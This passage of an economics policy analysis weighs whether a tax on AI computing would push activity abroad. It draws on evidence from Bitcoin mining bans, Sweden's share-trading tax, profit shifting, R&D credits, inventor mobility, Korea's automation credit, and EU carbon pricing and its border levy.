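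Miners could also move more easily than AI companies can. George and colleagues note that many mines sit in shipping containers that operators can relocate quickly, while AI data centers need advanced cooling and fiber-optic connections. Bitcoin's rules also gave miners more reason to move. The network pays out the same number of bitcoins however many machines are running, so when 45% of the computing power disappeared, each remaining machine won about 1.8 times as often. AI has no fixed payout whose shares grow for everyone else when one country drops out.

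This suggests that a modest tax would move far less AI computing than the ban moved mining, but the leakage rate could be higher or lower. The first work to leave could be whatever is easiest to move, such as requests that a developer can send to a site it already has abroad. Leakage would then be close to 100% of a small loss. If the tax mostly discourages work that was barely worth doing, leakage could be close to zero. The 31% to 44% from mining therefore can't serve as an upper limit for AI. It does show that leakage can stay well below 100% even when a government expels an unusually mobile industry overnight, which counts against ITIF's claim that a compute tax would only relocate investment.

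AI chips are also easier to repurpose than most mining machines, which can do little except mine Bitcoin. Miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used graphics processors, the kind of chip that also runs AI. In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and the computing power devoted to other coins that the same chips could mine immediately rose by about 30% of what Ethereum had used. The figure is rough because the coins' puzzles differ in difficulty. George and colleagues think it is a lower bound, since some owners probably sold their chips to other industries later. This is the closest available evidence of what happens to chips that a tax frees up, and it suggests that a good part of them would find new users almost at once.

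### Where AI computing could go

Northern Virginia has 13% of the world's data center capacity and 25% of the capacity in the Americas, so the Americas have about half of the world's total. AI computing is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China had 15%.

Electricity would be a large part of the reason data centers stayed in a country that taxed them. The biggest new data centers in Virginia draw 100 to over 200 megawatts each, and some planned campuses would draw more than 1,000, which is more than the state's largest nuclear reactor produces. A company that left because of a tax would have to find that much power in another country and give up a scarce connection at home, which another company might take. JLARC expects Virginia to struggle to supply even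 half of the electricity that data centers would like to use. When more companies want power than can get it, a small tax may change which companies build data centers without reducing the total amount built.

AI computing doesn't need to be as close to its customers as other computing does. JLARC points out that training can happen far from cities because it doesn't need quick responses. Inference is also easy to shift between existing sites, as George and colleagues note, but only until those sites are full.

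Singapore's restrictions on data centers pushed construction across the border into Malaysia. Singapore paused approvals for new data centers in 2019 and resumed them, with limits, in 2022. Developers built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Relocation was unusually easy in this case because Johor had cheaper land and was still close to customers in Singapore.

The Gulf states offer cheap energy and government money. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with several partners. They plan for it to reach 5 gigawatts, with a first stage of 200 megawatts due in 2026. The United States had no AI tax at the time, so the campus is evidence that developers will build in the Gulf, but not that a tax would make them move there. Like any move abroad, building there also puts model weights at risk.

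### Export controls and chip levies

The US government has some influence over where AI computing moves, because American companies design most of the best AI chips. Since October 2022, it has required a license to ship the most advanced ones to China, and in 2023 it extended the requirement to many other countries, including the Gulf states. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. At about 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling, 35,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, a small fraction of the planned campus's power. The government can therefore slow a move to the Gulf and make security measures a condition of the license.

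The controls do much less to stop a move elsewhere. Under the rules in force at the start of 2026, American companies needed no license to ship chips for their own data centers in Canada, Brazil or Mexico. The rules covered shipments but not rentals, so a Chinese developer could rent time on restricted chips in a country like Malaysia. If a US tax left data centers there with spare capacity, Chinese developers could rent some of it.

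Washington also taxes some of these chips. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licenses. In December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration collected the money through a 25% tariff on imports of a narrow group of advanced chips. The chips come from factories in Taiwan, and export rules require a US laboratory to test them before they go to China, so the tariff applies when they arrive for testing.

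The tariff exempts chips for data centers in the United States, along with those for research, startups, repairs, consumer products and government use. An H200 declared at $30,000 is therefore taxed $7,500 if it is going to a developer in China and nothing if it is going to one in Virginia. The cost falls on the foreign rival, which is the reverse of what critics of AI taxes fear. If chips account for half of a Chinese developer's cost of running a model and Nvidia passed on the whole tariff, that cost would rise by 12.5%, while Amodei's tax would add 3% to American prices. But the tariff doesn't affect Chinese developers who use Chinese chips or rent foreign ones, and it gives others a reason to do the same.

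The tariff's effect is hard to measure because other rules changed at the same time. The January rules limited sales of each chip to China to half the number sold in the United States, and the Chinese government had spent much of 2025 discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips at all. Low sales could result from the tariff or from either of these. For a tax on American AI, the export limits may matter more than the tariff. If a tax led American companies to buy 10,000 fewer chips, Chinese developers could not buy all of them, because the cap on their purchases would shrink as American sales fell.

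## Evidence from studies of firms, inventors and automation

A developer also depends on things that are easier to move than data centers, such as contracts, profits, research budgets and people. Governments have changed the taxes on all of these, and economists have measured what moved in response. Taxes on share trading are a useful first case because a trade can move to another country at almost no cost.

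### Share trading in Sweden

In January 1984, Sweden began to tax share trades at 0.5% for the buyer and 0.5% for the seller, and in July 1986 it doubled both rates. Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, explain that the tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers. A foreign investor who bought Ericsson shares through a London broker got the same shares and owed no tax.

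Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, studied 1980 to 1987 and found that much of the trading moved to London after the 1986 tax increase. According to the Government of Canada's *Financial Transactions Taxes*, Sweden lost 60% of trading in the 11 most traded share classes, or about 30% of all Swedish share trading, and more than half of all trading had left by 1990.

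Campbell and Froot's figures, from Sweden's central bank, suggest a smaller move. They show how much of the trading in large Swedish companies took place in Stockholm rather than London or New York.

| Year | Tax on buying and later selling | Stockholm's share, all shares | Stockholm's share, shares foreigners could own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2% | 61% | 47% |
| 1989 | 2% | 57% | 42% |
| 1990 | 2% | 56% | 42% |
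| 1991 | 1% | 52% | 40% |
| 1992 | None | 56% | 50% |

Even after Sweden abolished the tax in December 1991, 44% of the trading took place abroad. The figures start in 1988, so they can't show how much took place abroad before the tax. They also give every company equal weight, and about three quarters of the trading in Ericsson, the most traded company, took place abroad in 1988 and 1989. So the two accounts may disagree less than they seem to.

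Moving share trading out of Sweden was cheap, but it still took time. Large American institutions paid 1.36% in tax on buying and then selling Swedish shares in 1987 and 0.26% in 1990, although the legal rate stayed at 2%. Swedish investors found it harder to leave because the government charged three times the normal tax on money they moved offshore, so they mostly traded less.

Sweden extended the tax to bonds in January 1989, at no more than 0.03% for a purchase and sale. Bond trading fell by 85% in the first week and trading in bond futures by 98%, according to the Government of Canada. Investors had many untaxed substitutes at home, so they didn't need to go abroad. The Swedish government had expected the bond tax to raise 1.5 billion kronor a year, but it never raised more than 80 million. *Throwing sand in the gears*, a study by Barr and Sellin from Sweden's central bank, reports that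 turnover in the money market fell from about 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989, and attributes most of the drop to the tax.

A tax of 0.03% drove away proportionally more trading than a tax of 2%. The rate mattered less than how easily investors could find an equivalent and how much they stood to gain from each trade.

Britain's tax on share trading held up better. The government charged 0.5% to register the new owner of a British company's shares, wherever the trade took place, and raised about £800 million a year. Trading the shares themselves abroad did not avoid the tax, but some investors switched to untaxed substitutes. These included derivatives, which are contracts that track a share's price without transferring ownership, and American depositary receipts, which are certificates that stand for foreign shares and trade on American stock markets.

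The AI equivalent of Sweden's share-trading tax would be an origin-based tax on inference. Customers could avoid it by buying Kimi from a host in another country, about as easily as investors could call a London broker, and developers could do so by sending requests for closed models to their own servers abroad. Coelho's study of later share-trading taxes finds that fully electronic markets respond far more strongly than trading floors did. Electronic markets are the more relevant comparison because AI customers also buy through software.

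However, the comparison with Sweden overstates the danger of a small AI tax. In 1992, large American institutions paid about 0.3% in taxes, fees and commissions to trade shares at home, so Sweden's 2% tax was several times the normal cost of trading. An equivalent AI tax would be several times the price of the tokens, while Amodei's would add 3%. The trades that moved to London were also still in the same Swedish companies, just as a model that moves to a foreign server still has the same developer.

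### Profits on paper

A company can also move its profits without moving its staff or machines. Irwin and colleagues describe the usual method, in which a multinational transfers ownership of intangible assets, such as software, to an affiliate in a low-tax country.

Suppose an American developer earns $1 billion in profit and would owe $210 million at the US rate of 21%. It transfers the rights to its model to an affiliate in a country with a 5% tax rate, though the weights can stay on the same servers in Virginia. It then pays the affiliate $600 million a year to use the model. The developer now owes $84 million in the US and the affiliate owes $30 million abroad, which saves them $96 million, not counting any US tax on the affiliate's income.

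Real investment seems to respond less to tax than profits moved on paper do. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, summarizes research on where companies invest. Taxes matter less after a correction for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favor striking results), and other features of a location matter more. Irwin and colleagues don't estimate how much profit AI companies shift, so the comparison rests on research into other industries.

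Shifting profits abroad on paper doesn't change who builds the models, so it is mainly a problem for governments that want to tax AI companies' profits, as the Tax Foundation recommends. It could also weaken a token tax that applies only to US-based sellers, because a company could make a foreign affiliate the seller.

Since 2024, many countries have applied a minimum tax of 15% to the profits of multinationals with at least €750 million in annual revenue. In the example, this would raise the affiliate's tax from $30 million to $90 million and cut the saving from $96 million to $36 million. In January 2026, countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the top-up taxes that other governments charge on profits earned elsewhere. A low-tax country can still collect the 15% itself on profits that American companies book there, so the 15% minimum on those profits now depends on whether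 that country chooses to charge it.

The minimum tax exempts some of a company's profit in each country, based on its wages and equipment there. Servers in a low-tax country therefore shelter some profit, while patents and model weights don't. This slightly favors moving servers over moving intellectual property. The rules also cover only taxes on income, so they don't stop a country from attracting AI companies by having no token tax.

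### Research budgets

Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* has the evidence that best supports the critics. Minnesota introduced a tax credit for research and development in 1982, and by 2006, 32 states had one. Wilson compared company-funded research spending in each state from 1981 to 2004 (365 observations) with the after-tax cost of research in that state and in others. The comparison controls for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

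When research became 1% cheaper in a state, companies there eventually did about 2.5% more of it. When it became 1% cheaper in other states, they did about 2.5% less. Raising a state's research tax credit by one percentage point increased research there by 3% to 4% in the long run, but the national total hardly changed because nearly all of the gain came from other states. If a tax works like a credit in reverse, leakage between states is close to 100%.

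The share of a state's lost research that moves to other states, rather than disappearing, is uncertain. In Wilson's most precise estimates, a 1% increase in the cost of research in every state raises national research by 0.24%, with a standard error of 0.32, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as −0.4%. In that case, a single state that raised its costs by 1% would lose 2.5% of its research. About 0.4 points of that would disappear and the rest would move, a leakage rate of 84%.

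Wilson also cites many studies finding that companies do at least 1% less research when its cost rises by 1%. If this holds for the whole country, leakage between states would be about 60%. Chang (2012) used changes in federal law to isolate changes in state incentives that the states had not chosen, and also found a strong response. This makes it less likely that Wilson's result comes from states raising their tax credits when research is weak.

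A state that taxed AI research when other states did not would probably lose a good deal of it. If compute made up half of a developer's research costs, a 3% tax on compute would raise those costs by 1.5%, and Wilson's estimate implies that about 4% of the research would eventually leave the state.

Wilson's state results may not apply to a federal tax, because a company that moves a project from Ohio to Texas keeps the same federal laws, language and customers, and its staff don't need visas. Wilson suspects that multinationals could move research between countries fairly easily but leaves the question open. Wilson's state totals also don't show whether a company moved its own laboratory or lost ground to a rival in another state. This matters for AI safety because only the second changes who does the research.

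### Inventors and founders

Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patent records to follow inventors between the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland from 1977 to 2000. The study concentrates on "superstars", the 1% of inventors with the most-cited patents. They average 1,019 citations, compared with a median of 11 for all inventors.

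Countries that change their top tax rate often change other things at the same time. To isolate the effect of the tax, Akcigit and colleagues compared superstar inventors with slightly less successful ones in the same country and year. Both groups face the same policies and economic conditions, but superstars are more likely to earn enough to pay the top rate. If the number of superstars falls relative to the others after the top rate rises, the tax is probably the reason.

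The elasticities measure how the number of superstar inventors in a country responds to the net-of-tax rate, the share of each extra dollar that a top earner keeps. The elasticity is 0.02 to 0.03 for superstars in their home country and 0.63 to 1 for foreign superstars, depending on the comparison group. Suppose a country with 1,000 domestic and 200 foreign superstars raises its top rate from 40% to 46%, so that top earners keep 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60. It would lose two or three of the domestic superstars and 13 to 20 of the foreign ones.

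According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Makes an Inventor a Superstar?*, only 4.6% of superstar inventors and 0.6% of typical inventors move to another country. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors at multinationals were more likely to take advantage of lower taxes elsewhere. They also found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's tax rate if their company did much of its research there. A tax would therefore be less likely to drive away a developer with most of its researchers in San Francisco than one with laboratories in several countries.

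An AI tax would affect researchers only indirectly, through their pay. Suppose every American developer owed 3% of its revenue, and one with $10 billion in revenue took the whole $300 million out of its $2 billion research payroll. Pay would fall by 15%. If researchers responded as the superstars did, the number of foreign stars would fall by 9% to 15% and the number of American stars by less than 0.5%. This is an extreme case, since customers and shareholders would presumably bear much of the tax.

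The data cover only moves among rich democracies, so they can't show whether an American tax would send researchers to China. A researcher who leaves San Francisco for London hasn't necessarily joined a less careful developer.

Company founders respond to other taxes. A ballot initiative filed in California in 2025 proposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. To avoid it, they had to leave before knowing whether it would pass. In the weeks before that date, news outlets reported that technology founders and investors were opening offices, buying houses or moving their companies' registrations to other states, including Florida.

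None of those steps shows that a person has moved. Tax filings show residence, but they arrive months later, and California can dispute the claims of people who say they have left but keep a home there. Earlier evidence on the wealthy is mostly reassuring. A study of estate tax returns by Bakija and Slemrod, cited by Akcigit and colleagues, found that higher state taxes had very little effect on where wealthy Americans lived. But a one-time charge of $500 million on a $10 billion fortune is much larger than the differences between state taxes in that study, so more people might leave.

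A founder's move also changes little at the company. If the head of an AI developer moves to Miami, the researchers and servers stay where they were. The founder might later open offices nearby or start their next company there, but both would still be under American law.

### South Korea's cut to its automation credit

From 2002, South Korean companies could deduct part of the cost of automated equipment, including industrial robots, from their tax bills. In 2018 the government cut the rate from 5% to 3% for medium-sized companies and from 3% to 1% for large ones, leaving small companies at 7%. News outlets called this a robot tax, although the government was still subsidizing robot purchases.

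In a chapter, Braun and four colleagues used counts of new robots by industry from 2014 to 2021. After Korea cut its tax credit, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than the same industries in Japan. Within Korea, the drop was larger in industries where more companies lost part of the credit. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found in *Robots on Sale* that Japanese companies eligible for an equipment tax credit adopted more robots.

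A 30% drop is a very large response to a small price change. For a medium-sized company, the after-credit cost of a $100,000 robot rose from $95,000 to $97,000, or about 2%, which implies an elasticity of around 15. The new government also cut research credits for large companies and raised the corporate tax rate on the largest ones, and those changes probably caused some of the drop. A direct comparison of the number of robots also shows a fall relative to Japan, but it isn't statistically significant.

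Company accounts show that affected companies reduced investment by about 3% of their total assets on average, relative to similar unaffected ones. The whole reduction came from companies that were probably short of cash, judging by their size and age. These companies cut investment by 5% or more of their assets. Older and larger companies kept investing but apparently bought fewer robots and more of other things. Their sales and profits improved, which suggests that the credit had led them to buy robots that weren't worth the money.

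Warner's bill on data centers is similar, since it would also withdraw a tax break for one kind of equipment. If AI companies responded like Korean manufacturers, young developers that depend on outside money would cut back most, while cash-rich companies such as Google and Microsoft would continue mostly as before. A tax could therefore shift AI work between developers in the same country.

The effect on jobs was modest. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that affected companies increased employment. In the 2026 version, the average effect is indistinguishable from zero, and only the companies with easier access to money increased employment, by about 4%. Their wage bills didn't rise significantly, so the new jobs were probably low-paid. Braun cites a separate study of the reform by Kang and colleagues, which found a 3.8% rise in employment and lower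 earnings per worker at companies with revenue between 50 billion and 200 billion won.

Neither version of Braun's study measures relocation. The data come from the accounts of individual Korean companies, which exclude their foreign subsidiaries. If a company put its next robot in a factory in Vietnam, its Korean investment would fall just as if it had never bought the robot. But employment at the affected companies didn't fall, which is evidence against their having moved much production abroad.

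ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026) argues that slower automation doesn't protect jobs in the long run and can shift investment to places where companies raise productivity faster. ITIF offers no estimate of such a shift after 2018. Korea had about 1,000 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2021 and 1,012 in 2023, among the highest ratios in the world. This is only weak evidence against ITIF's argument, because the ratio would also hold steady if whole factories left Korea, taking their robots and jobs with them.

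## Evidence from carbon pricing

ITIF's warning that slowing automation in Korea pushes investment abroad resembles an old concern in climate policy. When a country charges companies for the carbon dioxide (CO2) they emit, rivals in countries without a charge can undercut them, and some of the emissions move abroad. Economists call this carbon leakage. Simulations typically predict that 5% to 25% of the avoided emissions reappear elsewhere, but several studies of what companies did under Europe's carbon market detect no leakage.

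### How a simulation produces a leakage rate

Most of the simulations model the whole world economy. Economists start with a table of what each country produced and traded in a past year. They add equations for how companies and households react to prices, then solve the model with and without a carbon price. Comparing the two solutions gives the leakage rate.

Leakage depends partly on how readily buyers replace domestic goods with foreign ones, which economists call the Armington elasticity. Suppose Europe makes 100 million tons of steel a year and imports 20 million, and making each ton emits two tons of CO2. A carbon price makes European steel 10% more expensive and leads European mills to cut their emissions per ton by 10%, while total steel use stays the same. At an Armington elasticity of 2, imports grow by 3.4 million tons. Foreign emissions rise by 6.8 million tons and European emissions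 fall by 26.1 million, so leakage, the foreign increase as a share of the European reduction, is 26%. At an elasticity of 4, imports grow by 7.2 million tons and leakage is 44%.

Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates of the carbon leakage rate from 25 studies. Among estimates that assumed no measures against leakage, the average rate was 14% and the highest was 41%. They then estimated how much each of the studies' assumptions changes the rate, holding the others constant.

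| Change in the assumptions | Change in the leakage rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model covers the whole economy, not just a few industries | +6 |
| Trade responds strongly to price differences instead of weakly | +3 |
| Countries with 71% of world emissions act, instead of Europe alone with 15% | −7 |
| The price covers all greenhouse gases, not only CO2 | −8 |
| The countries that act also tax the carbon in imports | −6 |

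Whole-economy models probably give higher leakage rates because they include a second route. When Europe burns less coal and oil, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more. Branger and Quirion report that researchers consider this the larger route. The closest parallel in AI is that a compute tax would free chips for other buyers, which could matter even if no customer changed suppliers.

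These assumptions explain a little under half of the variation, which means much of it comes from differences between models. Models also differ on whether a stricter policy raises the leakage rate. Branger and Quirion cite one in which the rate rises from 15% to 21% as Europe deepens its emissions cut from 10% to 30%, and another in which it falls from 32% to 27%.

### What companies did in Europe

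The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, limits total emissions from power plants and large factories. They must hand in one permit for every ton of CO2 they emit. Companies can trade permits, so the permit price works much like a per-unit tax on emissions.

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones. An earlier version drew on almost 4,000 firms, and a summary by the investment company Mirova dates the records to 1996 through 2012. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable fall in economic activity. The study also found no sign that they had outsourced polluting production to unregulated companies or foreign markets. Instead, they had invested in equipment that emitted less per unit of output. Such equipment costs a lot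 to install but makes each further unit cheaper to produce, which could explain why output didn't fall.

A multinational can move production more easily than a firm with one factory, because it already has plants in several countries. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) tracked the regional emissions of 1,122 companies, 261 of them under the European system, from 2007 to 2014. It found no shift of emissions out of Europe, even within energy-intensive companies or toward countries with lax climate policies. The data come from the Carbon Disclosure Project, to which companies report voluntarily, so the sample may lean toward those that take emissions seriously. Two of the researchers, Martin and Muûls, also worked on the French study, so the two results are not fully independent.

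Trade data would show a European steelmaker losing customers to an unrelated one in Turkey, which neither study would detect. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, calculated the carbon emitted in making the goods that Europe traded. If the carbon price had caused leakage, Europe's imports should have grown most in the industries where it raised costs most. They found no evidence of leakage with any of four measures of how strict the policy was, either in trade with each partner or in net trade. Their preliminary results put the carbon cost at between 0.1% and 50% of a product's price, so the industries differed enough for an effect to show up.

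But Wang and Kuusi, in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, studied much the same question with newer OECD trade data and concluded that some leakage had occurred. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them.

### Where emissions did move

California introduced its own permit system in 2013, and no other US state priced emissions from industry. Bartram, Hou and Kim compared changes at plants in and outside the system in *Real effects of climate policy* (2022). Their sample covers 2,806 industrial plants and 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015, according to Fisher College of Business' *Cap-and-trade, but at what cost?* Companies short of money shifted output and emissions from California to similar plants with spare capacity that they owned in other states, while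 companies with easier access to money did not.

This fits Wilson's finding that research moves readily between states. It also resembles the Korean case, in which companies short of cash made the largest cuts. The AI equivalent would be a young developer that sends its computing to a half-empty data center abroad but remains in charge.

The strongest evidence of leakage between countries comes from the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that obliged most rich countries to limit their emissions but set no limits for China or India. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) found that countries with binding limits increased the carbon in their imports from countries without them by about 8%, and that those imports became about 3% more carbon-intensive. Aichele and Felbermayr's column on an earlier version of the paper describes data covering 12 sectors and 38 countries from 1995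 to 2005.

The leakage rate depends on how much a country cut its own emissions, so an 8% rise in imported carbon doesn't mean 8% leakage. If producing a country's imports from countries without emissions limits released 50 million tons of CO2, an 8% rise would be 4 million tons. That would be 20% leakage if the country had cut its own emissions by 20 million tons, and 50% if it had cut them by 8 million.

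Felbermayr (2018) reported a result closer to what ITIF claims about compute. The Kyoto Protocol reduced emissions produced within countries that had accepted limits, but not their carbon footprints, which are the emissions caused by what their residents consume, wherever the goods were made. Taken literally, this means trade canceled the whole cut. Because governments that accept climate limits may differ from others in many ways, Felbermayr used ratification of the International Criminal Court to predict which would ratify Kyoto. Governments that like treaties tend to join both, and the court has no obvious effect on emissions. Even so, Kyoto may have had an effect on footprints that was too small to detect. China also joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, halfway through the period, and its exports boomed for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Statistical controls may not fully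 account for that boom.

### Low prices and free permits

The European studies mostly cover years when carbon prices were low. Permits fell below €10 a ton in the early 2010s and stayed there until 2018. Making a ton of steel in a blast furnace emits about two tons of CO2, so at €5 a permit, the permits for a ton of steel cost €10, less than 2% of a €600 selling price. At €80, roughly the permit price in 2023, they cost €160, or 27%. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues limit their conclusion to "modest differences in carbon prices between countries". Colmer and colleagues' data end before prices rose, so they can't show what happens at €80 either.

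Most manufacturers didn't even pay the low price on all their emissions, because governments gave them most of their permits for free. Suppose a steel mill emits 2 million tons of CO2 a year and gets free permits for 1.8 million of them. At €80 a permit, it pays €16 million a year instead of €160 million. It still has a reason to cut emissions, since it can sell any permit it doesn't need. It has little reason to leave, because a plant that closes loses free permits worth €144 million a year.

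In simulations, by contrast, leakage averages 14% when companies have no such protection, and most of the estimates assume a 20% emissions cut. These assumptions may explain much of the disagreement, and leakage through fuel prices may explain some of the rest. Regulated and unregulated firms in France pay the same world price for oil, so comparing them can't reveal extra oil use in India.

The low carbon prices are less of a drawback if the AI tax is also low. Amodei's 3% tax is closer to the €10 on a ton of steel than to the €160. The evidence is much less informative about a heavier tax, such as Casar's would be after a rise in unemployment. The evidence also comes from industries that received most of their permits free, and none of the proposed AI taxes includes a similar allowance.

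### Free permits, rebates and the border levy

The French manufacturers received nearly all their permits free and still cut emissions by 14% to 16%, so free permits seem to have left firms with a reason to cut. But governments give up the revenue from selling those permits. *EU Emissions Trading System* (Clean Air Task Force, 2026) values free permits at tens of billions of euros a year. Europe also gives more of them to industries it considers likely to relocate (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis, *A positive trade-off*, 2024), which gives every industry a reason to say it might leave.

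An output-based rebate gives a company permits or money back in proportion to how much it currently produces. If the mill in the example received 1.8 free permits for every ton of steel, an extra ton would cost it €16 in permits instead of €160. With a fixed number of free permits, an extra ton would still cost €160, because the mill would have to buy more permits or use ones it could have sold. The rebate protects sales better, but it keeps steel cheap and so gives builders little reason to use less of it. California gives out many of its industrial permits this way, though Bartram and colleagues found that some production left the state anyway.

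Both remedies suit a tax meant to change how companies produce, but not one meant to raise money. If Congress taxed compute and returned the proceeds to developers in proportion to the tokens they sold, token prices would barely change and few customers would leave, but no money would be left for Casar's child care jobs. The rebate could still reward developers that use less compute per token.

The EU plans to replace free permits in some industries with a levy on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) reports that it has been fully in force since January 2026. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making a product, at a price linked to that of EU permits. They can deduct a carbon price paid in the country of origin, and *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that payments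 under Turkey's trading system qualify. Suppose making a ton of Turkish steel emits two tons of CO2, and permits cost €80 per ton of CO2 in the EU and €20 in Turkey. Once free permits are gone, the importer owes 2 × (€80 − €20), or €120. Turkey could collect that money itself by raising its own carbon price, so it has a reason to tax carbon too.

The levy has no track record yet, so the evidence comes from models. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on February 1, 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*), so importers have built up a bill but haven't paid it. In the model estimates that Branger and Quirion collected, adding a border levy lowered the average leakage rate from 14% to 6%. Covering every industry instead of only the heaviest emitters made the largest difference, lowering leakage by a further 11 percentage points,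 while refunding the carbon price on exports lowered it by 4 points. A levy can't stop leakage through fuel prices, which is probably why some remains in most whole-economy models. Likewise, a levy on AI services would do nothing to stop chips freed by the tax from being used elsewhere.

Clausing et al. (2025) simulate carbon taxes in steel and aluminum, with and without a border levy. Without the levy, the tax reduces world supply and raises world prices, and the countries that impose it are usually worse off, not counting any climate benefit. The simulations also include a case where China joins the EU and Britain in taxing carbon, because China dominates both industries.

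Companies have already looked for ways around the levy. Importers can bring in steel that a foreign factory has lightly processed into a product the levy doesn't cover. On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to tighten the rules (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). The levy would cover 417 such products from 2028 (Silva, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, 2026). The deal also targets resource shuffling, in which a steelmaker with one clean plant and nine dirty ones, for example, could send the clean plant's steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without reducing its emissions. Makers of cars and farm machinery object that they often lack reliable emissions data, so officials would apply default values that may be too high. A tax on imported AI would run into similar problems.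 A foreign app built on an untaxed model would be like the lightly processed steel, and an American tax office couldn't easily check how many tokens the app used.

Europe has also found free permits hard to withdraw. In industries under the levy, they were due to shrink from 2026 and end in 2034. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed extending them to 2038 if companies plan investments in cleaner European plants, according to Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*. Companies that relocate outside the EU would have to return certain permits, according to ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets. Industries outside the levy would keep their free permits, and HSF Kramer expects a separate change to add about €6 billion worth between 2026 and 2030 (*EU ETS review*, 2026). By November, a leaked compromise included further concessions to industry,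 according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). Fear of leakage has shaped the policy even though researchers have found little leakage. An exemption for AI companies might be just as hard to end.

### Steel, cement and AI compared

AI differs from heavy industry in ways that mostly make leakage easier.

| | Steel | Cement | AI inference |
|---|---|---|---|
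| Cost of transport | Moderate; steel trades worldwide | High for its value, especially by road | Almost nothing |
| Capital at the site | Mills that last for decades | Kilns, usually near a quarry | Buildings and power supply last; operators replace servers about every five years |
| Time to switch supplier | Often months, with contracts and quality tests | Short, but only among nearby plants | Minutes on a marketplace, months at a large company |
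| Number of suppliers | Many, selling similar grades | Few within reach of a given buyer | A handful at the frontier, but over 20 hosts for some open-weight models |
| What a new supplier needs | A mill | A kiln and a quarry | Chips and a copy of published weights |

The most obvious difference between cement and AI inference is the cost of transport. Cement is so heavy relative to its price that a builder far from the coast can rarely afford to import it from another continent, whatever the tax. A million tokens of text take up about four megabytes, which cost almost nothing to send. Delay matters for some uses, but an AI customer in Ohio can usually buy from anywhere with a good connection.

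Capital investment keeps AI computing in place more firmly, though mainly at existing sites, much as a working mill keeps a steelmaker in place. But operators replace servers far sooner than steelmakers rebuild furnaces, so they can reconsider their location more often. The California study suggests that companies first move work to spare capacity they already own. Spare capacity in AI is scarce now, which limits how quickly computing could leave.

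The effect of the number of suppliers is less clear. A steel buyer can choose among many mills that sell similar products at thin profits, so a mill can't absorb much tax. Only a few developers sell the most capable models, and they may have enough profit on each token to absorb a 3% tax without raising prices. If all the frontier developers owe the tax, a customer who needs Fable 5.2's abilities has no untaxed equivalent. Routine work can be done with many different models, so that market is more like steel.

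The cost of expanding production limits leakage in steel, because a foreign steelmaker that wins a European customer must burn more coal and eventually build another mill. But once Moonshot has published a model's weights, any company with suitable chips can copy the model and sell access to it without paying for the training, so untaxed supply can grow as fast as companies can find chips. If a tax exempts open-weight models, as Cuban proposes, and so persuades more developers to publish, the weights will remain available even if the tax is later repealed.

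Carbon leakage rates also can't be used directly in the break-even condition for AI. A ton of CO2 does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so economists measure leakage in emissions, and a carbon price reduces total emissions as long as leakage is below 100%. If making steel abroad emits twice as much CO2 per ton, a 14% leakage rate means that only 7% of the lost steel production moved abroad. AI researchers can count tokens but can't measure the harm they do. If 14% of lost tokens moved to developers whose tokens are three times as risky, the added risk would cancel 42% of the reduction in risk.

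### When rivals copy the taxed firms' methods

Leakage can also be negative. A carbon price rewards companies for finding ways to emit less, and companies in other countries may adopt the same methods because they save fuel. Suppose a group of countries cuts emissions by 100 million tons, and 15 million reappear abroad. If foreign factories that emit 1,000 million tons copy a method that cuts their emissions by 2%, or 20 million tons, emissions abroad fall by a net 5 million tons and the leakage rate is −5%. In Branger and Quirion's collection, no estimate without a border levy was below zero, so the models provide no evidence that copying fully offsets leakage. Colmer and colleagues show that European firms invested in cleaner equipment, but their study didn't measure whether companies abroad followed.

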